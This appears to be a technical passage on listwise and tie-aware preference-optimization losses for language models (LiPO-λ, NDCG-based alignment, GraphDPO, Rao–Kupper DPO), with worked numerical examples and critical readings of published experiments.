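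Suppose the model currently ranks the responses Z, X, W, Y. With logarithms to base 2, W has a gain of 0.866 and is in third place, where $1/D$ is 0.5. Z has a gain of 0.149 and is in first place, where $1/D$ is 1. The weight of their pair is $0.717 \times 0.5 = 0.36$. The table gives all six weights for this ranking and for the judge's ranking.

| Pair | Model ranks Z, X, W, Y | Model ranks W, X, Y, Z |
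|---|---|---|
| W, X | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| W, Y | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| W, Z | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| X, Y | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| X, Z | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Y, Z | 0.05 | 0.01 |

In the wrong ranking, correcting the order of W and Z matters about 22 times as much as correcting the order of W and X. The gap between the judge's scores explains only part of this; the rest comes from Z being in first place. The pair W and Y gets little weight because the model ranks them next to each other near the bottom. At the first step, all the implicit scores are zero, so the positions depend on how the program breaks ties.

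Liu and colleagues argue that ignoring the judge's scores wastes information. A loss that uses only the order treats a list scored 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 like one scored 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

They tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue, using a 770-million-parameter T5 model. For each prompt, the model generated eight responses, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair. Each response's score was its average chance of winning these comparisons. The pairwise baselines were trained on all the pairs, which worked better than sampling one pair at a time.

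LiPO-λ beat pairwise DPO, Plackett–Luce DPO and PRO. Every method plotted by list size gained from having more than two responses per prompt, but only LiPO-λ kept improving as the lists grew. The team chose each run's checkpoint by its win rate under the same reward model that had labelled the data, which may favour losses that make the most use of that model's scores.

### Permutative preference alignment: training on NDCG itself

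LiPO-λ weights pairs by changes in DCG. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025) train on the metric itself in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, the published version of their earlier work on Ordinal Preference Optimization. They use normalised DCG (NDCG), which divides a ranking's DCG by the highest DCG those responses could have. The ranking Z, X, W, Y has a DCG of 1.15 out of a possible 1.51, so its NDCG is 0.76. Even the reverse of the judge's ranking has an NDCG of 0.69.

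NDCG is not usable as a loss in this form. It changes only when two responses swap places, so small changes in their scores usually have no effect and the gradient is zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore soften the sorting step, in three stages:

- A formula called NeuralSort turns the implicit scores into a table of probabilities, with the chance that each response belongs in each position.
- A rescaling step makes the probabilities for each response, as well as those for each position, add up to 1.
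- The program computes the expected gain at each position, applies the usual discounts and divides by the highest possible DCG. The loss is the negative of the result.

At the first step, every response is equally likely to be in every position, so each response's push is proportional to its gain minus the average gain. This difference is +0.37 for W, +0.24 for X, −0.27 for Y and −0.35 for Z. W and X get similar pushes, as do Y and Z, because the judge scored them similarly. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) also builds a loss from a differentiable form of NDCG.

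The team compared these losses on lists of eight responses scored by the reward model ArmoRM. The figures are win rates against the model before preference training, averaged over two reward-model judges and two benchmarks that GPT-4 judged.

| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best–worst pair | 57.09% | 67.38% |
| DPO, best-against-rest | 58.10% | 79.23% |
| DPO, all pairs | 58.68% | 78.25% |
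| Plackett–Luce DPO | 58.24% | 79.35% |
| LiPO-λ | 58.84% | 80.71% |
| Permutative preference alignment | 60.17% | 80.85% |

On Mistral-7B, the best–worst pair is 11 to 13 points behind, but its β also differed. Zhao and colleagues used 0.01 for that run and 0.05 for the others, choosing what worked best for each. On the smaller model, where every loss in the table used a β of 0.1, the best–worst pair trails by only 1 to 3 points. It's therefore unclear from this experiment how much of the Mistral-7B gap comes from using two responses instead of eight.

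The comparison with all pairs is the better test of whether a listwise loss helps, since all pairs uses the same eight responses and the same β. Plackett–Luce DPO scores slightly lower than all pairs on one model and slightly higher on the other. LiPO-λ beats all pairs by 0.2 and 2.5 points, and permutative preference alignment beats it by 1.5 and 2.6. These differences are small for benchmarks of this size, and most of LiPO-λ's lead on Mistral-7B comes from MT-Bench, the smaller of the two benchmarks. ArmoRM was also one of the judges, which could help the losses that use its scores.

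Two further experiments by the team suggest that the benefit doesn't come from optimising NDCG as such. A temperature setting controls how closely the softened version follows the true metric, and a closer match produced worse models. One reason they give is that the true metric changes only when responses swap places, so a more exact version gives many examples no gradient. They also replaced the gain $2^{\psi}-1$ with the plain score $\psi$, and the small model's win rate under one judge fell only slightly, from 64.3% to 63.5%.

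### Divergence-based alignment on five-way rankings

The losses described so far depend mainly on how the responses' scores compare with one another. Haldar and colleagues built a family of losses that depend on each response's own score. They treat a ranking as samples from two distributions, one favouring high-ranked responses and the other favouring low-ranked ones, and training estimates how far apart the two are.

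Each rank gets a weight $B$ for its role as a preferred response and a weight $A$ for its role as a lower-ranked alternative. In the formula the team used, a rank's $B$ is proportional to the number of responses below it, and a lower-ranked alternative counts for more the further down it is. For four responses, $B$ is 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0, and $A$ is 0, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.64. The two versions that worked best use different measures of distance, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence and the total variation distance:

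$$L_{\text{RKL}} = \sum_i \left(B_i\, e^{-s_i} + A_i\, s_i\right) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (A_i - B_i)\,\sigma(s_i)$$

Both start in much the same direction as Plackett–Luce DPO. The table compares the first steps of the main losses, with each row scaled so its upward pushes add up to 1.

| Loss | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
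| Plackett–Luce DPO | +0.64 | +0.36 | −0.07 | −0.93 |
| Good set against bad set, equal weights | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Permutative preference alignment | +0.60 | +0.40 | −0.43 | −0.57 |
| Reverse KL or total variation | +0.67 | +0.33 | −0.15 | −0.85 |

The losses begin to differ later in training. If all four responses become less probable by the same factor, the DPO and Plackett–Luce losses don't change, because the differences between the scores stay the same. The reverse-KL loss rises, since $e^{-s}$ grows quickly as a preferred response loses probability. With total variation, the gradient for a response is almost zero once its score is far from zero in either direction, which limits how far training drives down Z.

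For the experiments, the team collected five responses to each of 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and ranked them with a Skywork reward model. They kept the 2,279 prompts where each pair of adjacent responses in the ranking differed by at least half a reward point, and used 1,675 of these for training and 369 for testing. They trained models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, then checked whether each model's average log-probability per token put the five responses to each test prompt in the same order as the reward model.

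The figures are Spearman rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, averaged over five training runs. DPO and the ranked losses used the same number of training steps.

| Loss | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
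| Total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| Reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

Haldar and colleagues take Plackett–Luce DPO's advantage over DPO as evidence for training directly on the ranking. The advantage is real on two of the models but tiny, at 0.013 and 0.005, and on the 1.5-billion-parameter model it is about the size of the standard error. Changing the type of loss made a much larger difference than switching from pairs to rankings. The comparison also doesn't include a pairwise version of the divergence losses on the same data, so it can't show how much of their performance comes from using the ranking.

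The results for top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model ranks the best response first, are less consistent. Random guessing would score 20%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 20.3% before training, 24.7% with Plackett–Luce DPO and 27.3% with reverse KL. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 29.3% before training, and Plackett–Luce DPO did best with 30.5%. Total variation, which had the highest rank correlation on that model, lowered top-1 accuracy to 28.4%. With 369 test prompts, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so none of the methods clearly improved the larger model's top-1 accuracy.

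### Training on noisy rankings

The data for that experiment left out close calls. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, considered the opposite case, where the judge's ranking may be wrong. Their loss mixes the Plackett–Luce loss for the judge's ranking with the loss for the worst possible one:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{PL}}(\text{judge's ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}} L_{\text{PL}}$$

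The number $\rho$ sets how much doubt to allow for. The team proved that the worst ranking always lists the responses from the lowest current implicit score to the highest, so the program doesn't have to try every ranking.

The extra term counteracts overconfidence. Suppose the implicit scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, in the judge's order. The ordinary loss is 1.16 and the loss for the reversed ranking is 7.16, so with $\rho = 0.05$ the robust loss is 1.46. Widening the gaps between the scores would reduce the ordinary part but increase the reversed part. With only two responses, the two parts balance when the chosen response leads by 2.94, and training stops widening the lead there, whereas ordinary DPO never stops completely.

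Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback's four-response rankings after corrupting some of them in one of two ways. A near-tie error swaps the two neighbours with the closest scores, and a top-rank error moves a lower-ranked response into first place. They measured agreement with uncorrupted test rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

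| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett–Luce DPO | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie errors in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank errors in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The robust loss beat plain Plackett–Luce DPO in all eight noisy tests across two model sizes with ρ at 0.05, but in only one of the eight with ρ at 0.10. Most of the gains are below 0.02, and the method does worse on clean data by about as much, so it is worth using only if serious errors at the top of the rankings are common. A developer would also need some clean rankings to choose ρ.

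In the last row, where every training ranking has the wrong response in first place, DPO learns almost nothing about the true order, but Plackett–Luce DPO still learns a little. Moving Z to the top of the running example reverses three of the six comparisons but leaves W, X and Y in the right order relative to each other. This advantage comes from using all the responses, so training on all pairs would also provide it. The DPO baseline trained on chosen and rejected pairs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of comparisons from that of the form of the loss. With clean data, DPO did worse than Plackett–Luce DPO on the larger model but slightly better on the 600-million-parameter one (0.298 against 0.288).

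The team also ran an online version, in which the model writes new responses during training and a reward model ranks them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4 rated the trained model's answer as better.

| Model and loss | Two responses per prompt | Four responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ρ = 0 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
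| Qwen3-0.6B, ρ = 0.02 | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ρ = 0 | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, ρ = 0.05 | 27.7% | 28.9% |

Without the robust term, ranking four responses was slightly worse than comparing two. Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness makes the longer lists useful. Their results support a weaker claim, because most of the improvement already appears when the robust term is used with two responses, and adding two more responses contributes about a point or less.

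### Whether the trained model ranks responses correctly

A natural test of all these methods is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other one. Work by Chen and colleagues in 2024, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, suggests that both DPO and reinforcement learning struggle to improve ranking accuracy.

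The DPO loss depends on how far each response's probability has moved from the reference model's, not on the probability itself. Suppose W is preferred to X, but the reference model's log-probability is 40 higher for X, perhaps because X is shorter. With β = 0.1, W's implicit score must exceed X's by 4 before W becomes more probable. By then the gradient factor for the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, so training may stall with the loss already low but the pair still in the wrong order.

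Zhao and colleagues argue that training on NDCG should do better, because it requires only the right order and doesn't keep rewarding wider margins. In their measurements, it corrected more wrongly ordered pairs than DPO or LiPO-λ, though most corrections were possible only where the reference model was already nearly right. Their loss also sorts implicit scores, so it could reach a perfect NDCG while W remained less probable than X. They prove that their method corrects more pairs than DPO, but the proof assumes particular bell-shaped distributions for the log-probability differences.

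According to Haldar and colleagues, the trained model gives the better of two responses the higher probability if β is no larger than the difference between their ideal implicit scores divided by the reference model's log-probability advantage for the worse one. If the ideal difference is 1 and the advantage is 40, β must be 0.025 or less. A smaller β also lets the model move further from the reference, which has its own drawbacks. The condition assumes perfect training, which a short run may not achieve.

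In the 2026 measurements, models ranked responses only modestly well after training. In Haldar and colleagues' data, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model put 67.9% of test pairs in the right order before training and 70.0% after training with the best method. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing, to 56.6%. In Wu and colleagues' data, the best model trained on clean rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.362, which means it ordered about 68% of pairs correctly. These tests don't measure quite the same thing as Chen's ranking accuracy, because Haldar and colleagues average over tokens, which removes most of the advantage of short responses.

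A model that ranks existing responses better does not reliably write better ones. Reverse KL gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model the highest rank correlation, but total variation gave it the best results on AlpacaEval. The model trained with total variation beat its untrained version 81% of the time, compared with 70% for reverse KL and 57% for Plackett–Luce DPO. Some of those wins may reflect length or basic instruction-following, because the win rates were not corrected for length and the models had no instruction training beforehand. In the printed examples, the untrained model sometimes answered with an unrelated question, and the Plackett–Luce version sometimes repeated one token until it reached the length limit. Five-way rankings of other models' answers contain no examples of those failures, so a model can rank such answers fairly well and still fail in these ways when it writes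 its own.

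## Ties, incomparable responses and contradictory verdicts

The ranking W, X, Y, Z is a total order, but many judges do not produce one. W and X may both pass a test suite that Y and Z both fail. A language model that compares responses two at a time may rank W above X, X above Y and Y above W. In such cases, the developer has to decide which comparisons to keep before choosing a pairing scheme or a listwise loss.

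### Breaking ties at random

If W and X count as equal, and so do Y and Z, only the four pairs between the two groups remain. At the first step, training on these pairs pushes W and X up by 2 each and Y and Z down by 2 each.

A program that expects a strict ranking will break ties, either at random or by position in the list. This adds comparisons that carry no information. Suppose W and X tie for best, Y and Z tie for worst, and the program orders them W, X, Y, Z. Two of the six comparisons in the all-pairs scheme are then arbitrary, as are one of three in best-against-rest and two of three in adjacent pairs. The best–worst pair is still valid, because either top response beats either bottom one. The problem grows with the number of responses. If three of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, 15 of the 28 pairs set a correct answer against a wrong one and the other 13 are arbitrary.

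Random verdicts cancel out over many prompts, but a sampled response usually appears in only one set, so the model is trained on a single arbitrary verdict about it and can memorise that verdict. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, give an example from a widely used version of UltraFeedback. GPT-4 scored two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois 8.5 each, and both have the same content. The one marked as chosen ends with "Confidence: 95%", so DPO will make that ending more probable for no reason.

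### GraphDPO: comparing only across layers

GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Pairs*, is a listwise loss for responses that fall into tied groups. It works in four steps:

- The model being trained writes several responses to a prompt, and an automatic checker scores them.
- Responses with equal scores form a layer, and the layers are ordered by score.
- Each response above the bottom layer gets its own loss term, which sets it against every response in the lower layers and ignores the rest of its own layer.
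- The program averages these terms.

With $s$ for the implicit score, the term for response $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \text{ in lower layers}} e^{s_j}}$$

In the example, the loss compares W with Y and Z together, and separately does the same for X. Before averaging, the first step pushes W and X up by 0.67 each and Y and Z down by the same amount. With only two responses, one better than the other, the loss reduces to DPO's.

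Multi-Preference Optimization, which compares the good responses as a group with the bad ones, also avoids comparing W with X, but it differs from GraphDPO once W gets ahead. If W's implicit score has risen to 2 while the other three are still at zero, the group loss with equal weights pushes W up by 0.17 and X by only 0.02. GraphDPO pushes W up by 0.21 and X by 0.67, because X has its own term and still scores no higher than Y and Z. GraphDPO therefore keeps raising every good response instead of concentrating on one.

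With more than two layers, GraphDPO also starts by raising partial successes much more, relative to the best responses, than ordinary DPO does. Liu and colleagues describe a programming prompt on which two programs passed all the tests, three passed 60% and three passed none. Of the 28 possible pairs, 21 contain programs from different layers. GraphDPO's initial pushes, before averaging, are +0.86 for each perfect program, +0.46 for each partial one and −1.04 for each failure. Ordinary DPO on the same 21 pairs would give pushes in the ratio 6 to 1 to −5. Raising partial programs more may help when perfect programs are rare, but it could also teach the model to produce partial solutions instead of complete ones.

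The method can also add a known correct solution to the prompt's set and rank it above every worse response. This introduces an extra term whose weight starts at 2 to 2.5 and falls to 1 during training.

### What the GraphDPO results test

The team trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with eight responses per prompt. It trained the reasoning version on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the instruction-following version on APPS, a set of programming problems. The figures are accuracies in percent or, for APPS, the pass rate on hidden tests. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the group's average, and SWEPO is a weighted relative of Multi-Preference Optimization.

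| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.89 | 32.80 | 44.22 |
| GRPO | 85.59 | 84.00 | 68.67 |
| DPO, best–worst pair | 87.05 | 82.70 | 68.35 |
| PRO | 88.82 | 82.30 | 68.84 |
| LiPO | 89.65 | 85.40 | 68.96 |
| Multi-Preference Optimization | 89.98 | 84.50 | 67.72 |
| SWEPO | 91.29 | 85.00 | 67.38 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 | 87.40 | 72.93 |
| GraphDPO with reference solutions | 92.75 | 88.87 | 73.76 |

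GraphDPO leads on all three tasks, but the experiments mostly test how a loss handles ties and provide little evidence about graphs. An answer in GSM8K or MATH is either right or wrong, so there are never more than two layers. On APPS, only 17.8% of the prompts that the team examined produced three or more layers.

The clearest evidence on that question comes from a smaller experiment with two responses per prompt. The team's version of PRO is GraphDPO without the layers, so the two losses should be identical when one answer is right and the other wrong. When both are right or both wrong, GraphDPO skips the prompt, while PRO trains on an arbitrary order. GraphDPO reached 88.78% on GSM8K and PRO 86.7%. That gap of about 2.1 points is more than half the 3.7-point gap with eight responses. Each figure comes from a single training run.

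With two responses, GraphDPO is the same as DPO on the pairs that have a clear winner, yet it scored higher than best–worst DPO with eight responses (87.05%). The best–worst baseline may have trained on arbitrary pairs whenever all eight answers were right or all were wrong, which would be common on a task where the model starts at 81%. The experiment didn't test DPO on every pair of responses from different layers, so it can't show whether the joint loss adds anything to dropping the tied pairs and using the rest.

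Liu and colleagues argue that the number of layers matters. On APPS, the gain over the untrained model was 16.8 points for prompts with two layers, 25.9 for three and 36.2 for four or more. But the last group has only 13 prompts, and the breakdown doesn't include any other training method. The two-layer group has 329 of the 400 prompts, although the paper says only 47% of prompts had at least two layers. The group therefore seems to include prompts on which all eight programs scored the same, many of them probably too easy or too hard to leave much room for improvement.

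The starting score on MATH-500 is also suspiciously low for a reasoning model. Training responses were limited to 2,000 tokens, and if the same limit applied in testing, many of the starting model's answers would have been cut off before reaching a result. In that case, much of each method's improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit. GraphDPO leads LiPO by 2 points on MATH-500, but with 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

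Reference solutions helped most when there were few responses per prompt. On GSM8K, they added 3.0 points with two responses and 0.3 with eight. On MATH-500, they still added about 1.5 points with eight responses.

### Losses that learn from ties

GraphDPO ignores tied pairs, as do most developers. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO. However, a tie is also a judgment that a loss function can use.

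Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with two older models that allow a third outcome. In the Rao–Kupper model, the judge notices a difference only if it is large enough. If $d$ is the chosen response's lead in implicit score and $\alpha$ the threshold, then

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss})$$

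The team set $\alpha$ to log 3, or about 1.1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. A response that scores 2 points higher than another then wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. When a pair has a clear winner, the loss is the DPO loss with $\alpha$ subtracted from the score difference. For tied pairs, the gradient pulls the two scores together and is zero once they are equal.

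The Davidson model instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Its setting in these experiments has a simple interpretation, because the probabilities factor:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d/2)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2)$$

Taking negative logs gives the ordinary DPO loss with β halved, each clear pair counted twice and each tied pair counted once in each direction. A developer can therefore train with this model in standard DPO software by listing the pairs this way.

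To test the losses on translation, the team sampled 32 translations per sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, the team used a DPO-trained model to find the pairs with the smallest margins and treated those as ties. Adding tied pairs to plain DPO, with the slightly better response marked as chosen, made the outputs worse on both tasks. Models trained on both clear and tied pairs with the tie-aware losses performed about as well as DPO on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model.

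Training on ties also made models better at recognising them. On new Chinese–English translation pairs, with β at 0.1, a model trained by DPO on clear pairs alone identified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. It gave most tied pairs a strong preference. The Rao–Kupper version identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties. On this evidence, a developer who wants only better outputs loses little by discarding ties. The case for keeping them is stronger if the model's implicit scores will serve as a reward model, or if the model has to stay near the reference model.

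Guo and colleagues also use the Rao–Kupper model. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 0% to 30% of them ties, and report better preference accuracy than DPO. They report an advantage even on data without ties, which can't come from learning about ties because the loss is then DPO with a constant margin.

In both papers, the ties come from equal or similar scores. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which applies a tie model to reward learning, lists the lack of human-annotated data with ties as a limitation. People who declare a tie may mean something else, such as that both answers are unacceptable.

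### Responses that don't fit into layers

Layers work when ties are transitive, meaning that if a ties with c and c ties with b, then a ties with b. Counting small gaps as ties can break this rule. Suppose a judge scores a at 0.9, c at 0.8 and b at 0.7, and the developer counts any gap below 0.15 as a tie. Then c ties with both a and b, but a beats b.

The same pattern appears when responses are incomparable. Suppose program a passes tests 1, 2 and 3, program b passes tests 1 and 2, and program c passes tests 4 and 5. Program a passes every test that b passes, plus test 3, but c can't be compared with either of them unless the developer is willing to trade one test for another.

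No layer is right for c. Putting it with a creates a verdict that c beats b, and putting it with b creates a verdict that a beats c. The first-step pushes from GraphDPO's formula, before averaging, show the effect:

| Treatment of c | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a against b | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| c in the upper layer | +0.50 | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| c in the lower layer | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

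GraphDPO's APPS experiments sort programs by the share of tests they pass, so c would join b in the lower layer, and training would push c below a program that fails two tests c passes. This is reasonable if all tests matter equally. The formula also works without layers, using only the judge's comparisons, but Liu and colleagues did not test that version.

### Separators

Training on every comparison can distort the utilities, even when all the comparisons are genuine. The consistency condition for total orders has an equivalent for partial orders, which Khetan and Oh describe in terms of separators. A separator is a response that the judge has ranked against every other response and placed above at least one of them.

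Their example has six items. Item a beats b and d, b beats c, c and d beat e, and e beats f. Following these chains gives 13 of the 15 possible ordered pairs, and only d's comparisons with b and c are missing. Item a is a separator because every other item is below it, and e is one because a, b, c and d are above it and f is below. Items b, c and d are not separators because each has an unknown comparison. Pairs of a separator with an item below it can be used without bias. Item a has five such pairs and e has one, so 6 of the 13 pairs remain. Item f adds none because nothing is below it.

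The three responses A, B and C from the earlier example, with utilities 1, 0 and −1, show how the other pairs cause bias. Suppose the judge names only the worst response. Each verdict gives two true comparisons but no separator, because the two better responses are unordered. C comes last with probability 0.702, B with 0.245 and A with 0.053. A therefore beats C in the data about 13 times as often as C beats A, a log-odds of 2.58 when the correct value is 2. Fitting all the pairs puts A 1.52 above B and B 1.05 above C, when both gaps should be 1. If the judge named the best response instead, that response would be a separator and the pairs would give the right utilities.

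Applied strictly, the rule can leave nothing to train on. If W and X are tied above Y and Z, there are no separators, and none of the four remaining pairs qualifies. A developer can avoid both the bias and the loss of data by adding up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all the total orders that agree with the verdict, which Khetan and Oh give as the exact likelihood. With $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ for the exponentials of the four utilities, the order of Y and Z drops out, and the probability that W and X are the top two is

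$$\frac{w}{w+x+y+z}\cdot\frac{x}{x+y+z} \;+\; \frac{x}{w+x+y+z}\cdot\frac{w}{w+y+z}$$

Khetan and Oh warn that such sums become too long for large sets. They are short for a handful of responses. Four correct answers out of eight need 24 terms, and the six-item example needs three. Sums of this length add negligible computation compared with running the language model. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, instead extend the Davidson model so that several items can tie for first place in a choice.

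The theory best fits a judge who ranks noisily and reports a fixed part of the ranking, such as the two best of four, because Khetan and Oh assume that the shape of the partial order is set in advance. With an automatic checker, the number of correct answers varies, and two correct answers are tied because both are correct, not because someone withheld their order. The separator rule is therefore a poor reason to discard most of the pairs in such data.

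### Judges who contradict themselves

A judge that compares responses two at a time can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking is consistent with all three verdicts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds such loops in comparisons between three models' answers to the same instruction, both when the models are similar in strength and when they are very different.

A developer who trains with DPO on all three pairs doesn't need to repair the loop. Each response wins once and loses once, so the upward and downward pushes on its implicit score cancel at the start of training, and the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. A complete loop therefore acts like a three-way tie. If all three responses also beat D, the initial pushes are +1 for each of them and −3 for D. The loop is a problem when the developer needs a ranking, for example to pick a best–worst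 pair, or when the data contains only part of the loop.

Counting wins is the simplest way to get a ranking. *Reasoning Arena* (2026), which uses comparisons as a reward for reinforcement learning, describes the full version, in which a judge compares every pair and each response's score is its share of wins. If the verdicts on three responses form a loop, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three get equal scores and the contradiction becomes a tie.

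Another approach removes the contradictory verdicts. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) draws a graph with an arrow for each verdict and searches it for loops. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, go further and repair the graph:

- The judge compares every pair twice, with the order swapped, and two conflicting verdicts count as a tie.
- An algorithm finds each group of responses in which a chain of verdicts leads from any response to any other and back.
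- Within each group, the program reorders the responses by their number of wins.
- It then discards every original verdict that disagrees with the new order.

About 80% of the data survived. Yu and colleagues report that 67.96% of responses were in contradictory groups when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge, but this overstates how often the judge's preferences were circular. If A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, all three count as contradictory, though a consistent judge that can't detect small differences would produce that pattern. A single long loop also makes every response in it count as contradictory.

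The team used the data to train judges, not models that write responses. After filtering, the judges were more consistent, with the share of responses in contradictory groups falling from 64.28% to 50.50%, but their agreement with human annotators rose by only 0.6%. There is therefore little reason to expect that removing loops alone would produce much better preference pairs.

### Fewer comparisons by assuming transitivity

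Comparing every pair of K responses takes K(K−1)/2 judgments. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) finds the best response with K−1 judgments. The judge compares the first two responses, then compares the winner with the next response, and continues to the end of the list. This finds the right winner if the judge's preferences are transitive and its verdicts do not depend on which response it reads first.

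If the preferences form a loop, the result depends on the order of the list. When A, B and C form a loop, the last one in the list always wins, because the winner of the first comparison loses to the remaining response. Ties favor earlier responses, since the current winner stays in place, and if every comparison is a tie, the method returns the first response. Chen and colleagues found many ties because all the responses came from one model.

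Other methods make a few more comparisons to get a fuller ranking. *Reasoning Arena* compares each new response with the current best, median and worst. *ArenaRL* (2026), also a reinforcement-learning method, uses K−1 comparisons for a rough ranking and another K−1 for a knockout tournament seeded from that ranking. It orders responses knocked out in the same round by their average scores.

| Method | Comparisons | K = 4 | K = 8 |
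|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | K(K−1)/2 | 6 | 28 |
| Against best, median and worst | 3K−6 | 6 | 18 |
| Rough ranking, then knockout | 2K−2 | 6 | 14 |
| Sequential, best response only | K−1 | 3 | 7 |
| Sequential, best and worst | 2K−3 | 5 | 13 |

The last row adds a second pass through the losing responses to find the worst. With four responses, this finds a best–worst pair in five comparisons instead of six, but comparing all six pairs would also reveal any loops. The savings become worthwhile with longer lists.

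The best evidence for sequential comparison comes from a test in which Llama-3.1-70B judged five responses per UltraFeedback prompt in two ways. When it picked the chosen and rejected responses directly from the whole list, a second model agreed with its choice on 66.4% of prompts for responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 73.3% for responses from Mistral-7B. When it compared responses sequentially, agreement rose to 82.3% and 86.5%. Chen and colleagues report that direct picking often favoured the first response in the list. They did not test comparing every pair, so their results show that pairwise judging beats picking from a list, but not that K−1 comparisons are enough.

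The training results are harder to interpret because the baseline data came from the reward model ArmoRM, so the judge changed along with the procedure. For Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO, the win rate rose from 58.1% to 73.1% on AlpacaEval 2, but only from 79.9% to 80.5% on Arena-Hard. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter one gave almost the same results (72.9% and 80.7%). Mixtral-8x7B judged these benchmarks and also measured agreement in the earlier test, so neither result shows that people would prefer the chosen responses.

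## Using the score gap: pair weights, margins and soft labels

Plain DPO ignores the gaps between the judge's scores, so at the start of training it weights W against X, with a gap of 0.1, the same as W against Z, with a gap of 0.7. Several methods use the gap in the loss, and they differ mainly in whether the loss stops increasing the preferred response's lead once it is large enough.

### Three places for the gap

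Let $\Delta$ be the chosen response's lead in implicit score and $g$ the gap between the judge's two scores. The gap can enter the loss as a weight, as a margin or as a soft label:

$$L_{\text{weight}} = -w(g)\,\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m(g))$$

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad p = \sigma(\gamma g)$$

The weight $w$ and the margin $m$ usually grow with the score gap. In the soft-label loss, $p$ is the target probability that the chosen response is better, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly $p$ approaches 1 as the gap grows. With $\gamma = 5$, $p$ is 0.62 for W against X and 0.97 for W against Z.

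The push on a pair is the rate at which its loss falls as $\Delta$ grows. It is $w\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ with a weight $w$, $\sigma(m-\Delta)$ with a margin $m$, and $p-\sigma(\Delta)$ with a soft label $p$. The table compares the three pushes for the closest and most distant pairs that include W.

| Loss | First push, W–X | First push, W–Z | Lead where the push ends, W–X | Lead where the push ends, W–Z |
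|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | None | None |
| Weight, w = g | 0.05 | 0.35 | None | None |
| Margin, m = 5g | 0.62 | 0.97 | None | None |
| Soft label, γ = 5 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

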